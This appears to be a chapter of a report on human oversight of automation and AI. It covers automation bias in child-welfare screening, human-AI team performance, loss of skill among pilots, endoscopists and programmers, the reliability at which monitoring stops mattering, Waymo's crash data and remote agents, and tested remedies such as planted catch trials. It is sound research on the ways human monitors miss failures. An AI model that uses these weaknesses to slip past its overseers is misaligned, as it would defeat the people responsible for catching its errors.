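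The zeros didn't fall at random, so the underscored cases may have differed in other ways. But the extra investigations seem to have been justified. The county offered services to the family in more than half of the underscored cases it investigated, compared with 15 percent of the others in the same band. The caseworkers who decided whether to offer services could not have been copying the tool, because they never see the score, as the county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

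There is less evidence that staff resisted scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all flagged cases and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake, so they rejected wrong flags somewhat more often than flags overall. But in a later, more careful analysis, Fogliato and colleagues found that staff investigated wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag. This may be a sign of commission errors, though the result rests on only 41 cases and could be due to chance. Staff also needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flag, so some may have accepted flags they doubted to avoid seeking approval.

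Eubanks's account and the data are compatible. A screener can feel inclined to follow a score and still act on what the caller said. The tool did influence the staff. After its introduction, they investigated 77 percent of the cases it rated as most likely to end in removal, up from 65 percent, and 49 percent of the others, down from 61 percent. Eubanks was also there only three months after the launch, while the data cover more than a year.

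Several features of the job probably helped the screeners. They could look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They also had information from the call itself, which the tool didn't take into account. An overseer who sees only the software's summary of a claim has none of these advantages.

The screeners' discretion also kept the racial gap in investigations considerably narrower. After the tool arrived, they investigated 62 percent of the cases involving Black children and 53 percent of the others. If the county had investigated the same number of cases but chosen them by score alone, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent.

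### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

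The average combines two kinds of cases. Adding the AI tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a person corrects four of its ten mistakes. The person improves the result only if they change fewer than four of the 90 correct answers to wrong ones. As the AI gets better, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to spoil.

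People and AI together also did worse on decisions than on creating things such as text or images, which is discouraging because oversight consists mostly of decisions. But the experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, before most people had used a language model at work, and later trials give mixed results. The doctors who consulted ChatGPT scored far below the model alone. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with the chatbot averaged about 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for people alone and slightly less than 51 percent for the chatbot, which was right about half the time. In the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, where people and the AI were about equally good at judging beer reviews, the two together did better than either alone.

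An overseer can be worth having without meeting this standard. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either the person or the system does alone. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis tested the third and measured average performance. Many people would still want a screener who wrongly sends investigators to five families but notices one child in serious danger, even though that screener lowers the share of correct decisions.

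## Loss of skill in people who supervise instead of doing

Many of the screeners in Allegheny County had learned to judge calls before the tool existed, which helped them notice when its score was wrong. That advantage may not last, because people who once did the work get out of practice and their replacements may never do it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" to mean losing a skill through disuse. Never acquiring the skill is a separate problem, and there is better evidence for it.

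### How skill fades, and why taking over needs more of it

Bainbridge thought that manual skill and knowledge of the process both fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". After months of monitoring, someone who used to change a setting in one go has to make a change, wait to see what happens and correct it.

People also develop knowledge of a process only by applying what they know and seeing whether it works. Operators who have run a plant themselves use their ideas about what the process might do to devise a response to an unfamiliar fault. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could replace this experience, because students have nothing to connect the lessons to and soon forget them.

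Lost skill does the most harm when an operator has to take over from the automation, because something is already wrong and the usual actions may not work. If the temperature keeps swinging after an out-of-practice operator adjusts a valve, the cause may be the original fault or the operator's own clumsy adjustment. Unlike a practised operator, they can't rule out their own adjustment, and they have to make extra corrections when they are busiest.

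The first people to oversee an automated plant may cope with emergencies largely because they spent years running it by hand. Their company may not notice this. It might conclude that monitoring is enough to prepare someone for the job, and find out otherwise only when they retire. Some operators seem to have wanted to keep practising manual control. At one automated plant, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

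### What would show that automation caused a decline

Suppose the benefits office tests its overseers on files without the software's help. They caught 80 percent of the errors before the software arrived and catch 65 percent a year later. The rules may have become more complicated in the meantime. If colleagues who kept deciding claims by hand fell from 80 to 75 percent, the software accounts for only 10 of the 15 points:

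(65 − 80) − (75 − 80) = −10.

This calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is safest if the office chose at random who would use the software. The office would also have to make sure that people were trying equally hard, since someone who is used to help may look less carefully without having lost any skill.

In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) reviewed the evidence from aviation and medicine and concluded that none of it isolates the effect of lost practice.

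### Airline pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. The pilots had trained thoroughly in flying by hand but had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. While approaching the airport area without the autopilot or the display that shows how to steer, they strayed significantly from their assigned course on 1 of 48 assignments, speed on 7 and altitude on 5. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0, 4 and 1, and the difference could be due to chance.

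The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. They had to navigate by older radio beacons, which require pilots to keep track of their position and reset the equipment along the way. Only one finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Nearly all could still work the radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next.

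The researchers also switched off the warning system without telling the pilots, and then made instruments fail. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five didn't compare that altimeter with the others, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times. Bainbridge worried about this sort of take-over, in which the fault is confusing and there is little time to think.

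The results resemble those of a 1971 study of pilots who stopped flying for four months. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of a flight. Research on other unused skills, cited by Gan and Gan, also finds that thinking skills fade faster than physical ones. Manual skill may therefore last longer than Bainbridge feared, provided that people learned it well. Casner and colleagues warn that the next generation of pilots may not do as well if airlines begin to put less emphasis on hand-flying in training.

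Still, the experiment can't show that automation caused the pilots' errors. The researchers tested them once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group, so the pilots may never have been good at sorting out puzzling failures. They had also practised the two kinds of skill unequally, since eleven at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but none practised with the old beacons. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. The researchers suggest that pilots lose the skill when they stop following what the automation does, but distraction during the session could also cause errors without any loss of skill.

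Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. This supports the idea that skill fades without practice, although better pilots may also choose to fly by hand more often.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system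 arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 examinations before its arrival and 22.4 percent of the 648 after.

This design compares the same doctors over time, but has no group that never used AI. Other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Doctors may have been more rushed, and nobody recorded how long they spent looking. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything that might have differed.

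The detection rate in examinations with AI is also hard to explain by lost skill alone. Randomised trials had found that such systems raise detection by about eight percentage points on average, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Some other change, such as different patients or less time, may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

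The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about a fifth, much like the main result. Another, weaker objection, from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is that this fall wasn't statistically significant, which is hard to square with real skill loss. But the study may have been too small to rule out chance. The critics have a better point about advanced adenomas, which doctors found just as often as before.

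Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. To rule out other trends over time, they argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. The same argument makes it less likely that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas.

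Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent afterwards. A decline as large as the one in Poland looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. However, AI hadn't helped these doctors while they had it, so they may not have relied on it much. The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI and were no worse after losing it than before they had it, but they were gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

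Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland fades once AI is gone. That would fit a change of habit, or a skill that comes back quickly with practice. Even a temporary lapse can be serious for an overseer, because the first hours after a machine fails may matter most.

### Programmers who never learn the skill

A before-and-after study would miss the effect on people who never had the skill. Someone who joins a benefits office after it adopts the software, and never decides a claim alone, may catch 40 percent of errors without help in the first week and still catch 40 percent four years later. Their performance has not declined, but a caseworker from the previous generation might have reached 80 percent in the same time.

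Randomised trials are better suited to this problem, because researchers can assign beginners to different ways of learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, but only half had access to an AI assistant, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

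Programmers who had used AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower, out of 27, than those who hadn't, and they weren't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer of a coding agent most needs. The researchers think the gap arose because people who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

The assistant was assigned at random, so this is good evidence that access to AI reduced what people learned. It doesn't show that anyone lost a skill, because nobody knew Trio beforehand. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gap lasted. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that such gaps can persist. In a later test, 12 of 29 students who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 1 of 26 who had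 worked without it.

Another set of trials found that people performed worse after brief use of AI, but they probably had not lost a skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took the assistant away. In the second experiment, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for the others. People are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, and missed practice and lower effort could explain the whole difference. The group without AI had just practised on 11 problems, and people who had asked the AI for answers were also more likely to skip problems once it was gone.

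AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later scores on work done without it by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained after a week. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a larger gain among dental students who had used ChatGPT alongside training videos. How people use the assistant may explain why the trials disagree. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked for explanations or only about concepts averaged 65 percent or more on the quiz, while those who left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged less than 40 percent. These groups had only two to seven members each, and people chose their own approach, so the comparison is only suggestive. Approving a coding agent's work is much closer to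 handing over the task than to asking for an explanation.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Many people who use calculators can no longer do long division quickly. This seldom causes problems because calculators almost never get a sum wrong, a flat battery is obvious from the blank screen, and users can fetch another calculator instead of having to carry on by hand. If calculators gave a believable wrong answer once in every 50 sums, users would need arithmetic skills to notice the errors. Even with a perfect calculator, someone who types an extra zero gets a wrong answer that looks normal, so it still helps to be able to estimate.

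Programmers can probably forget some things safely for the same reason. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because people can easily correct errors of syntax, the exact form in which code has to be written, by searching for the answer or asking an AI. A program with a missing bracket usually won't run, so the failure is obvious. But a program that charges some customers twice may run normally, and the programmer who approves it is responsible for noticing the mistake.

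The pilots' navigation skills fail the test for a different reason. Flight computers are very reliable, but airlines still expect the crew to navigate if one fails. An airline could let its pilots lose this skill if it had another dependable way to navigate. In the benefits office, a wrong refusal looks just like a right one, so overseers need to know the rules for as long as the office relies on them to catch mistakes.

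Designers can sometimes remove the need for a person to take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. The benefits office could stop its software and make provisional payments until engineers had fixed it, so nobody would have to decide 1,000 claims a day by hand. But if the software doesn't detect its own mistakes, somebody still has to know enough to see when to stop it.

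A company might instead plan to retrain people when it needs their skills. Gan and Gan show why the retraining can come too late. Suppose an office needs 100 units of skill throughout an outage, loses 10 percent of its skill each month, and has to wait four months for new training to take effect. It will go through three monthly losses before then, so it has to start with 100 / 0.9³, or about 137 units.

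Gan and Gan also modelled an organisation that weighs the cost of keeping people in practice against the harm from missed errors. With the least informative automated checker, the organisation catches 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. With the most informative one, it catches 99.3 percent while the checker works, but it stops paying for routine practice and catches only 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. The example is invented, but it shows that an organisation can knowingly let skills decline without anyone being complacent. This may be the right decision, since a better checker lowers the total expected cost in the model. People who depend on the organisation during an outage might still prefer that it had paid for the practice.

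## How reliable a system must be before human monitoring stops mattering

An organisation that stops paying for practice because its automated checker seldom fails assumes that the checker is reliable enough to need little human monitoring. "Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem" (2019) argues that people stay alert when a system is plainly poor, because they expect it to fail, and that a near-perfect system hardly needs an alert person. The danger lies with systems that work well enough to win people's trust but still fail often enough to do harm.

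On their account, people become more complacent as a system improves. The danger from complacency also grows at first, but drops almost to zero as the system approaches what they call "better than human" reliability. For example, drivers pay no attention to how an automatic gearbox changes gear, which is safe because the gearbox is so reliable.

When a mistake could do serious harm, a machine should therefore not take over a decision unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert at that kind of decision. If no machine is good enough to make the whole decision, an organisation can automate only the parts that a machine can do to this standard.

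The group also makes an exception for tools that fall well short of the standard, provided that a person still makes the decision. A program that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend draws on far more past cases than any judge could know, so it may be useful even if it is often wrong. But the group urges great caution, because such a tool may improve gradually until judges come to rely on it without noticing.

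### When a better system makes things worse

If the system gets a share f of cases wrong and the overseer misses a share m of those failures, the share of all cases in which a failure gets through is f × m. The invented figures below show how this could work for three versions of the benefits software.

| Software | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Share caught (%) | Wrong decisions sent out per 1,000 |
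|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Good | 40 | 30 | 28 |
| Excellent | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |

The good software makes less than half as many mistakes as the poor software, but nearly three times as many mistakes reach claimants. With the excellent software, the overseer catches almost no mistakes, but claimants are still better off than with the good or poor software.

A more reliable system makes things worse only if the share of failures missed rises by a larger factor than failures fall. Between the poor and the good software, failures fall by a factor of 2.5, while the share missed rises sevenfold, from 10 to 70 percent. Between the good and the excellent software, failures fall by a factor of eight, but the share missed can rise by a factor of only about 1.4 at most, because it is already 70 percent.

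A large enough improvement in the software outweighs any loss of vigilance, because the overseer can't miss more than 100 percent of the failures. The poor software and its alert overseer together let through 10 wrong decisions per 1,000. Any software that makes fewer than 10 mistakes per 1,000 will do better, even if the overseer checks nothing. In general, an improvement is safe if it cuts failures by a larger percentage than the overseer used to catch.

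How much more reliable a system must be to make up for lost monitoring depends on what share of failures the overseer was catching. If the overseer caught 90 percent, the new system must cut failures by more than 90 percent to be sure of doing better with no one catching any. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands they saw. With overseers like them, an agent that proposed 14 percent fewer dangerous commands would be safer even if they approved every one.

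Even past that point, checking can be worthwhile. Suppose, as before, that checking a claim costs $10 and a wrong decision does $5,000 of harm. The excellent software gets 1 claim in 200 wrong, so a check that catches 90 percent of errors is worth $22.50 on average, and one that catches 5 percent is worth $1.25. Only the first is worth more than it costs, so the office should either pay for an effective check or stop checking.

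### Whether poor systems keep people alert

Evidence is mixed on whether people monitor less reliable automation more carefully. Bagheri and Jamieson found that people caught a larger share of failures when the automation was less reliable, but May, Molloy and Parasuraman found no level of reliability at which complacency disappeared. In the 1993 gauge experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, busy people missed about two thirds of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant. This was so even though, for half of these people, the automation left 7 of every 16 faults unfixed.

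An employer therefore can't assume that people will stay alert because a tool is bad, especially if they are busy with other work. This also weakens the exception for poor tools, since a judge with many cases may follow a risk score that everyone knows is unreliable.

People may miss a larger share of a better system's failures and still miss fewer in total. In the gauge experiments, the better automation left two faults unfixed in each ten-minute block, 71 percent fewer than the seven left by the worse one. People could have missed more faults with the better automation only if they had been catching more than 71 percent of those left by the worse one. If both groups in 1993 caught about a third, people missed 4.7 faults per block with the worse automation and 1.3 with the better one.

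Searches for rare targets mostly show the same result, with people missing a larger share of the targets but fewer in total. In the image searches by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of common targets and 30 percent of rare ones. In 1,000 images, that means 35 missed targets when half of the images contain one and only 3 when 1 percent do. The game with 78 illegal items may be an exception. Players missed 73 percent of the rarest items and 8 percent of the more common ones, a ninefold difference. The rarest items appeared less than a sixth as often, so players missed more of them in total if they appeared more than about a ninth as often, and fewer if they were rarer than that.

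None of these results clearly shows that a more reliable system lets more failures through. The good software in the table shows what could happen, but nobody knows how often it does. The gauge experiments used automation far less reliable than an autopilot, and they counted every failure equally. After months without a failure, an overseer who has lost skill and situation awareness may respond poorly, so that each failure does more damage. A fair test would multiply f × m by the average harm of a failure that gets through.

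### What "better than human" leaves out

The 2019 group treats "better than human" and "near perfect" as the same standard, but a system can outperform humans and still be far from perfect. The group mentions software that predicted 75 percent of a set of US Supreme Court rulings correctly, compared with 60 percent for 83 legal experts. The software was still wrong a quarter of the time, so a lawyer who could spot its mistakes would be very useful.

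Software that makes fewer errors than a human reduces errors when it replaces a human working alone, even if nobody checks it. If a caseworker gets 4 percent of claims wrong and the software gets 3 percent wrong, switching to the software lowers the error rate. But the same software can increase errors if it replaces worse software that an alert person was checking. The poor software and its alert overseer let through errors in only 1 percent of claims. If the office switched to the 3 percent software and the overseer's catch rate fell to 30 percent, errors would get through in 2.1 percent of claims.

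A system can also make fewer errors than people and still do more harm, if its rare errors are severe enough. Suppose caseworkers make 40 mistakes per 1,000 claims, each doing $500 of harm, for a total of $20,000. The software makes only 5, but one in ten of these cuts off a family's entire income and does $100,000 of harm. If the others do $500 each, the expected harm is more than $52,000 per 1,000 claims. To apply the rule sensibly, the office would have to compare harm as well as error rates, and it would need a great many cases to learn how often the worst errors occur.

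Machine errors can also come all at once, whereas caseworkers seldom all make the same mistake at once. Software that handles 1,000 claims a day and gets 0.5 percent of them wrong might make five mistakes every day, or none for 199 days and then 1,000 on the next. The average is the same, but 1,000 families without money on one day could overwhelm the people who handle appeals. A daily sample of 50 files would reveal such a failure immediately, so some human monitoring can be worth keeping even if nobody reviews individual decisions.

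Finally, a system may outperform humans only under the conditions in which it was tested. If the government changes the benefit rules, the error rate of software trained on old claims may rise from 0.5 to 10 percent overnight. The overseer, who has learned to expect no mistakes, might still catch only 5 percent of them and let through 95 wrong decisions per 1,000. The 2019 rule partly addresses this by requiring good performance in the particular domain, but someone has to notice that the domain has changed.

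An objection to setting the standard high is that people die during the wait. Waymo, a Google subsidiary that runs driverless taxis, cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled when to introduce self-driving cars. Introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a reason not to require "considerably" fewer errors, at least if early use doesn't slow later improvement or provoke a ban. But the study applies to cars that drive themselves without supervision. A car that depends on its driver to catch its mistakes may be less safe than its makers expect.

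### Taking the driver out of the car

In 2019 the group judged that self-driving cars fell far short of its standard. Most automation sold to private drivers still requires a person to watch the road, which puts it in the dangerous middle of the curve. Waymo has instead offered the public driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the company had about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles and was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas by October 2026.

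Waymo's latest crash comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The table shows crashes with any injury per million miles.

| Area | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 |
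| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Human crash rates vary much more from city to city than Waymo's do, so how much safer a car is than a human driver depends a good deal on which humans it is compared with. Waymo also raises the human figures to account for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which the US road-safety regulator estimates at 32 percent of the total. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74 percent below the human rate instead of 82 percent, which is still a large difference.

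An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar result with older data, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The count depends on the researchers' judgement, but they would have had to miss more than two thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes to erase the difference. They also found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

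The two studies' results differ more for individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4 percent more crashes, though from a small sample. The studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its figures for human drivers to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

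Both studies compare the cars with all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, whereas the comparison in the 2019 rule is with a proficient human. Waymo explains that a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. One study of insurance claims used a somewhat stricter comparison, with people driving recent car models. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles, but people who drive newer cars aren't necessarily better drivers.

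The evidence is weaker for fatal crashes because they are rare. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles to test whether its cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. Suppose human drivers on the same streets had one fatal crash per 100 million miles (an invented figure). Over 271 million miles, they would average 2.7 fatal crashes, and equally dangerous cars would have none about 7 percent of the time by chance. Serious-injury crashes are common enough to compare, and Waymo's cars have far fewer of them, which makes a higher death rate less likely but doesn't rule it out.

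Conditions can change as well. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities in it get hardly any snow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo has spread to 15 cities, its cars have kept meeting situations they have no script for. The crash figures also pool every version of the software Waymo has used on public roads. A new version could bring a new fault to every car that runs it, and the pooled average would take a long time to reveal it. Waymo tests each version before release for this reason.

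Outsiders can't make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because American companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS concludes that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. A regulator would need the other companies' mileage figures before it could enforce a better-than-human rule.

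Putting a person back behind the wheel would probably add little safety. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a Waymo car has one about every 1.5 million miles. If it averaged 20 miles an hour, an overseer would wait roughly 75,000 hours between injury crashes, or about 37 years of full-time work. Rafaela Vasquez's job in Tempe was already too monotonous for most people to do well, and that car needed help far more often. The crash data can't confirm this, however, because although some of the Waymo crashes that IIHS examined happened with a person supervising, the study had no matching mileage to calculate a rate.

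### The people who remain

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time to help 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice not control* (2026). With one agent for every 43 cars, each car would get about 1.4 seconds of attention a minute if the agents tried to watch the whole fleet. Instead, they respond when a car requests help, for example when it can't determine how to get past an obstruction. They don't passively watch live video, and the software resolves most of its own requests before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*.

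This arrangement removes most of the attention problem, because the agent answers a question instead of watching for a rare fault. But it works only when the car detects that it needs help. If the software misclassifies a closed road as open with high confidence, no agent will find out in time.

The agents can also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven self-driving companies, describes a case investigated by the NTSB in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo had told the senator that its software can reject an agent's suggestions, but in this case it didn't. Markey's office raises two possible explanations, both of which would be capacity problems. The agent may not have had an American driving licence, since Waymo's agents abroad,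 about half of the total, need only a local one, or a slow connection may have left the agent with an outdated picture.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their agents step in. Waymo says remote help is part of why it has been able to expand safely, so its crash rates measure the software and the agents together. Outsiders can't use those rates to work out how the cars would perform if nobody answered their requests for help, or how many agents Waymo will need as its fleet grows.

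## Which remedies have been tested

If a system can't run safely without an overseer, the employer has to help that person do the job better. The cheapest way is to warn them that the system makes mistakes.

### Training and warnings

Warning overseers about automation bias is meant to correct their attitude. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some students about this bias before a simulated flight. These students followed fewer wrong recommendations than the others, but they missed just as many events that the computer had failed to announce. People can doubt a recommendation, but they have no cue to check when the computer announces nothing.

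People may check an automated system more carefully if they have seen it fail than if they have only been told it can. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the program fail during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting its diagnoses, though the training didn't fully eliminate complacency. The study was small, and an employer who wants to copy the training would have to build realistic practice cases.

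The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges must receive written warnings about COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The 2019 group doubts that such warnings change much. A judge who sees the same warning in every file may soon stop reading it.

### Accountability and a second overseer

People may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions to someone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer errors in simulated flights when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. By contrast, an office that judges its overseers by the number of claims they process per hour gives them a reason to check less.

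The result may not apply to experts, since Mosier's group had earlier found no clear effect from making professional pilots accountable. Pilots who already felt answerable for how they used the automation did make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Reviewing decisions also takes a manager's time, and overseers who fear blame may protect themselves by objecting too often.

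Adding a second overseer has helped less in tests than the arithmetic suggests. If two people each catch 60 percent of errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84 percent. But people who share a task often put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. If loafing cuts each person's catch rate to about 37 percent, the pair catches about 60 percent, the same as one person working alone. In the *Automation Bias and Errors* study, two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people flying alone. Two people who judge the same case without seeing each other's answer should have less opportunity to loaf, but the employer still has to pay both.

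### Breaks and hands-on work

Breaks can help with lapses of attention, as Mackworth showed when a half-hour rest restored detection. European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes of something else. Buser and colleagues (2023), in *Time on Task and Task Load in Visual Inspection*, tested that limit at an international airport for four months. In their study, 22 screeners worked for up to an hour while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. The share of threats detected stayed stable over the hour when the workload was not high. When it was high, screeners sped up and missed more. The right interval therefore depends on how fast the work arrives, and a fixed rule may waste staff time on quiet days.

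Instead of giving overseers a rest, an employer can have them do the machine's job for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used the simulation with the joystick, pumps and gauges. Halfway through the second of three half-hour sessions, they returned the gauges to some participants for ten minutes. Every group had caught few of the automation's failures before that, but the people who worked the gauges by hand caught significantly more afterwards. Detection also improved when the researchers returned the task only to people who had been monitoring badly, which requires less manual work.

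The experiment was too short to show how long the benefit lasts or whether it preserves skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if their company won't take that idea seriously. A primitive simulator can teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately takes an expensive, realistic one. Occasional unaided work may not be enough, since the Polish endoscopists whose detection rate fell had been using AI on some days and working without it on others.

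### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

An overseer who forms a view before seeing the machine's can compare the two. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to make meals healthier by swapping an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions than simply showing the suggestion with an explanation did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy hard thinking.

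Later trials directly compared making a judgement before and after seeing a system's advice. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether defendants were guilty, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the tool's advice were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the tool.

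Deciding first therefore seems to make people more independent without necessarily making them better at telling good advice from bad. Whether that helps depends on how reliable the software is. Suppose deciding first leads the benefits office's overseers to catch 20 percentage points more of the wrong decisions, but also to reverse another 1 percent of the right ones. With software that is 98 percent reliable, they would catch 4 more errors per 1,000 claims and introduce about 10 new ones. With software that is 70 percent reliable, they would catch 60 more and introduce 7.

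The radiologists took no longer when they answered first, perhaps because they had to read the X-ray anyway. In the benefits office, if staff decided all 1,000 daily claims before seeing the software's answer, at half an hour each, they would need 500 hours a day, and the software would save almost no time. The 2019 group makes the same complaint about asking judges to reach their own view before they consult a risk score, which comes close to telling them not to use it. An office could instead ask staff to decide first on a small sample of claims, which would also keep its overseers in practice.

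### Planted errors

A catch trial is an error planted to test whether the overseer notices it. Airports have used the idea for years. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and after responding, the screener sees a message that the item was fictitious. The method mainly addresses inattention and the habit of answering "nothing there" that people develop when targets are rare.

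The best evidence comes from experiments that concentrated the planted items into a short period. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, tried several ways to stop people missing rare weapons in simulated bags, and most failed. They succeeded with a brief period in which weapons were common and people learned after each bag whether they had been right. When weapons became rare again and the feedback stopped, people remained more willing to report one.

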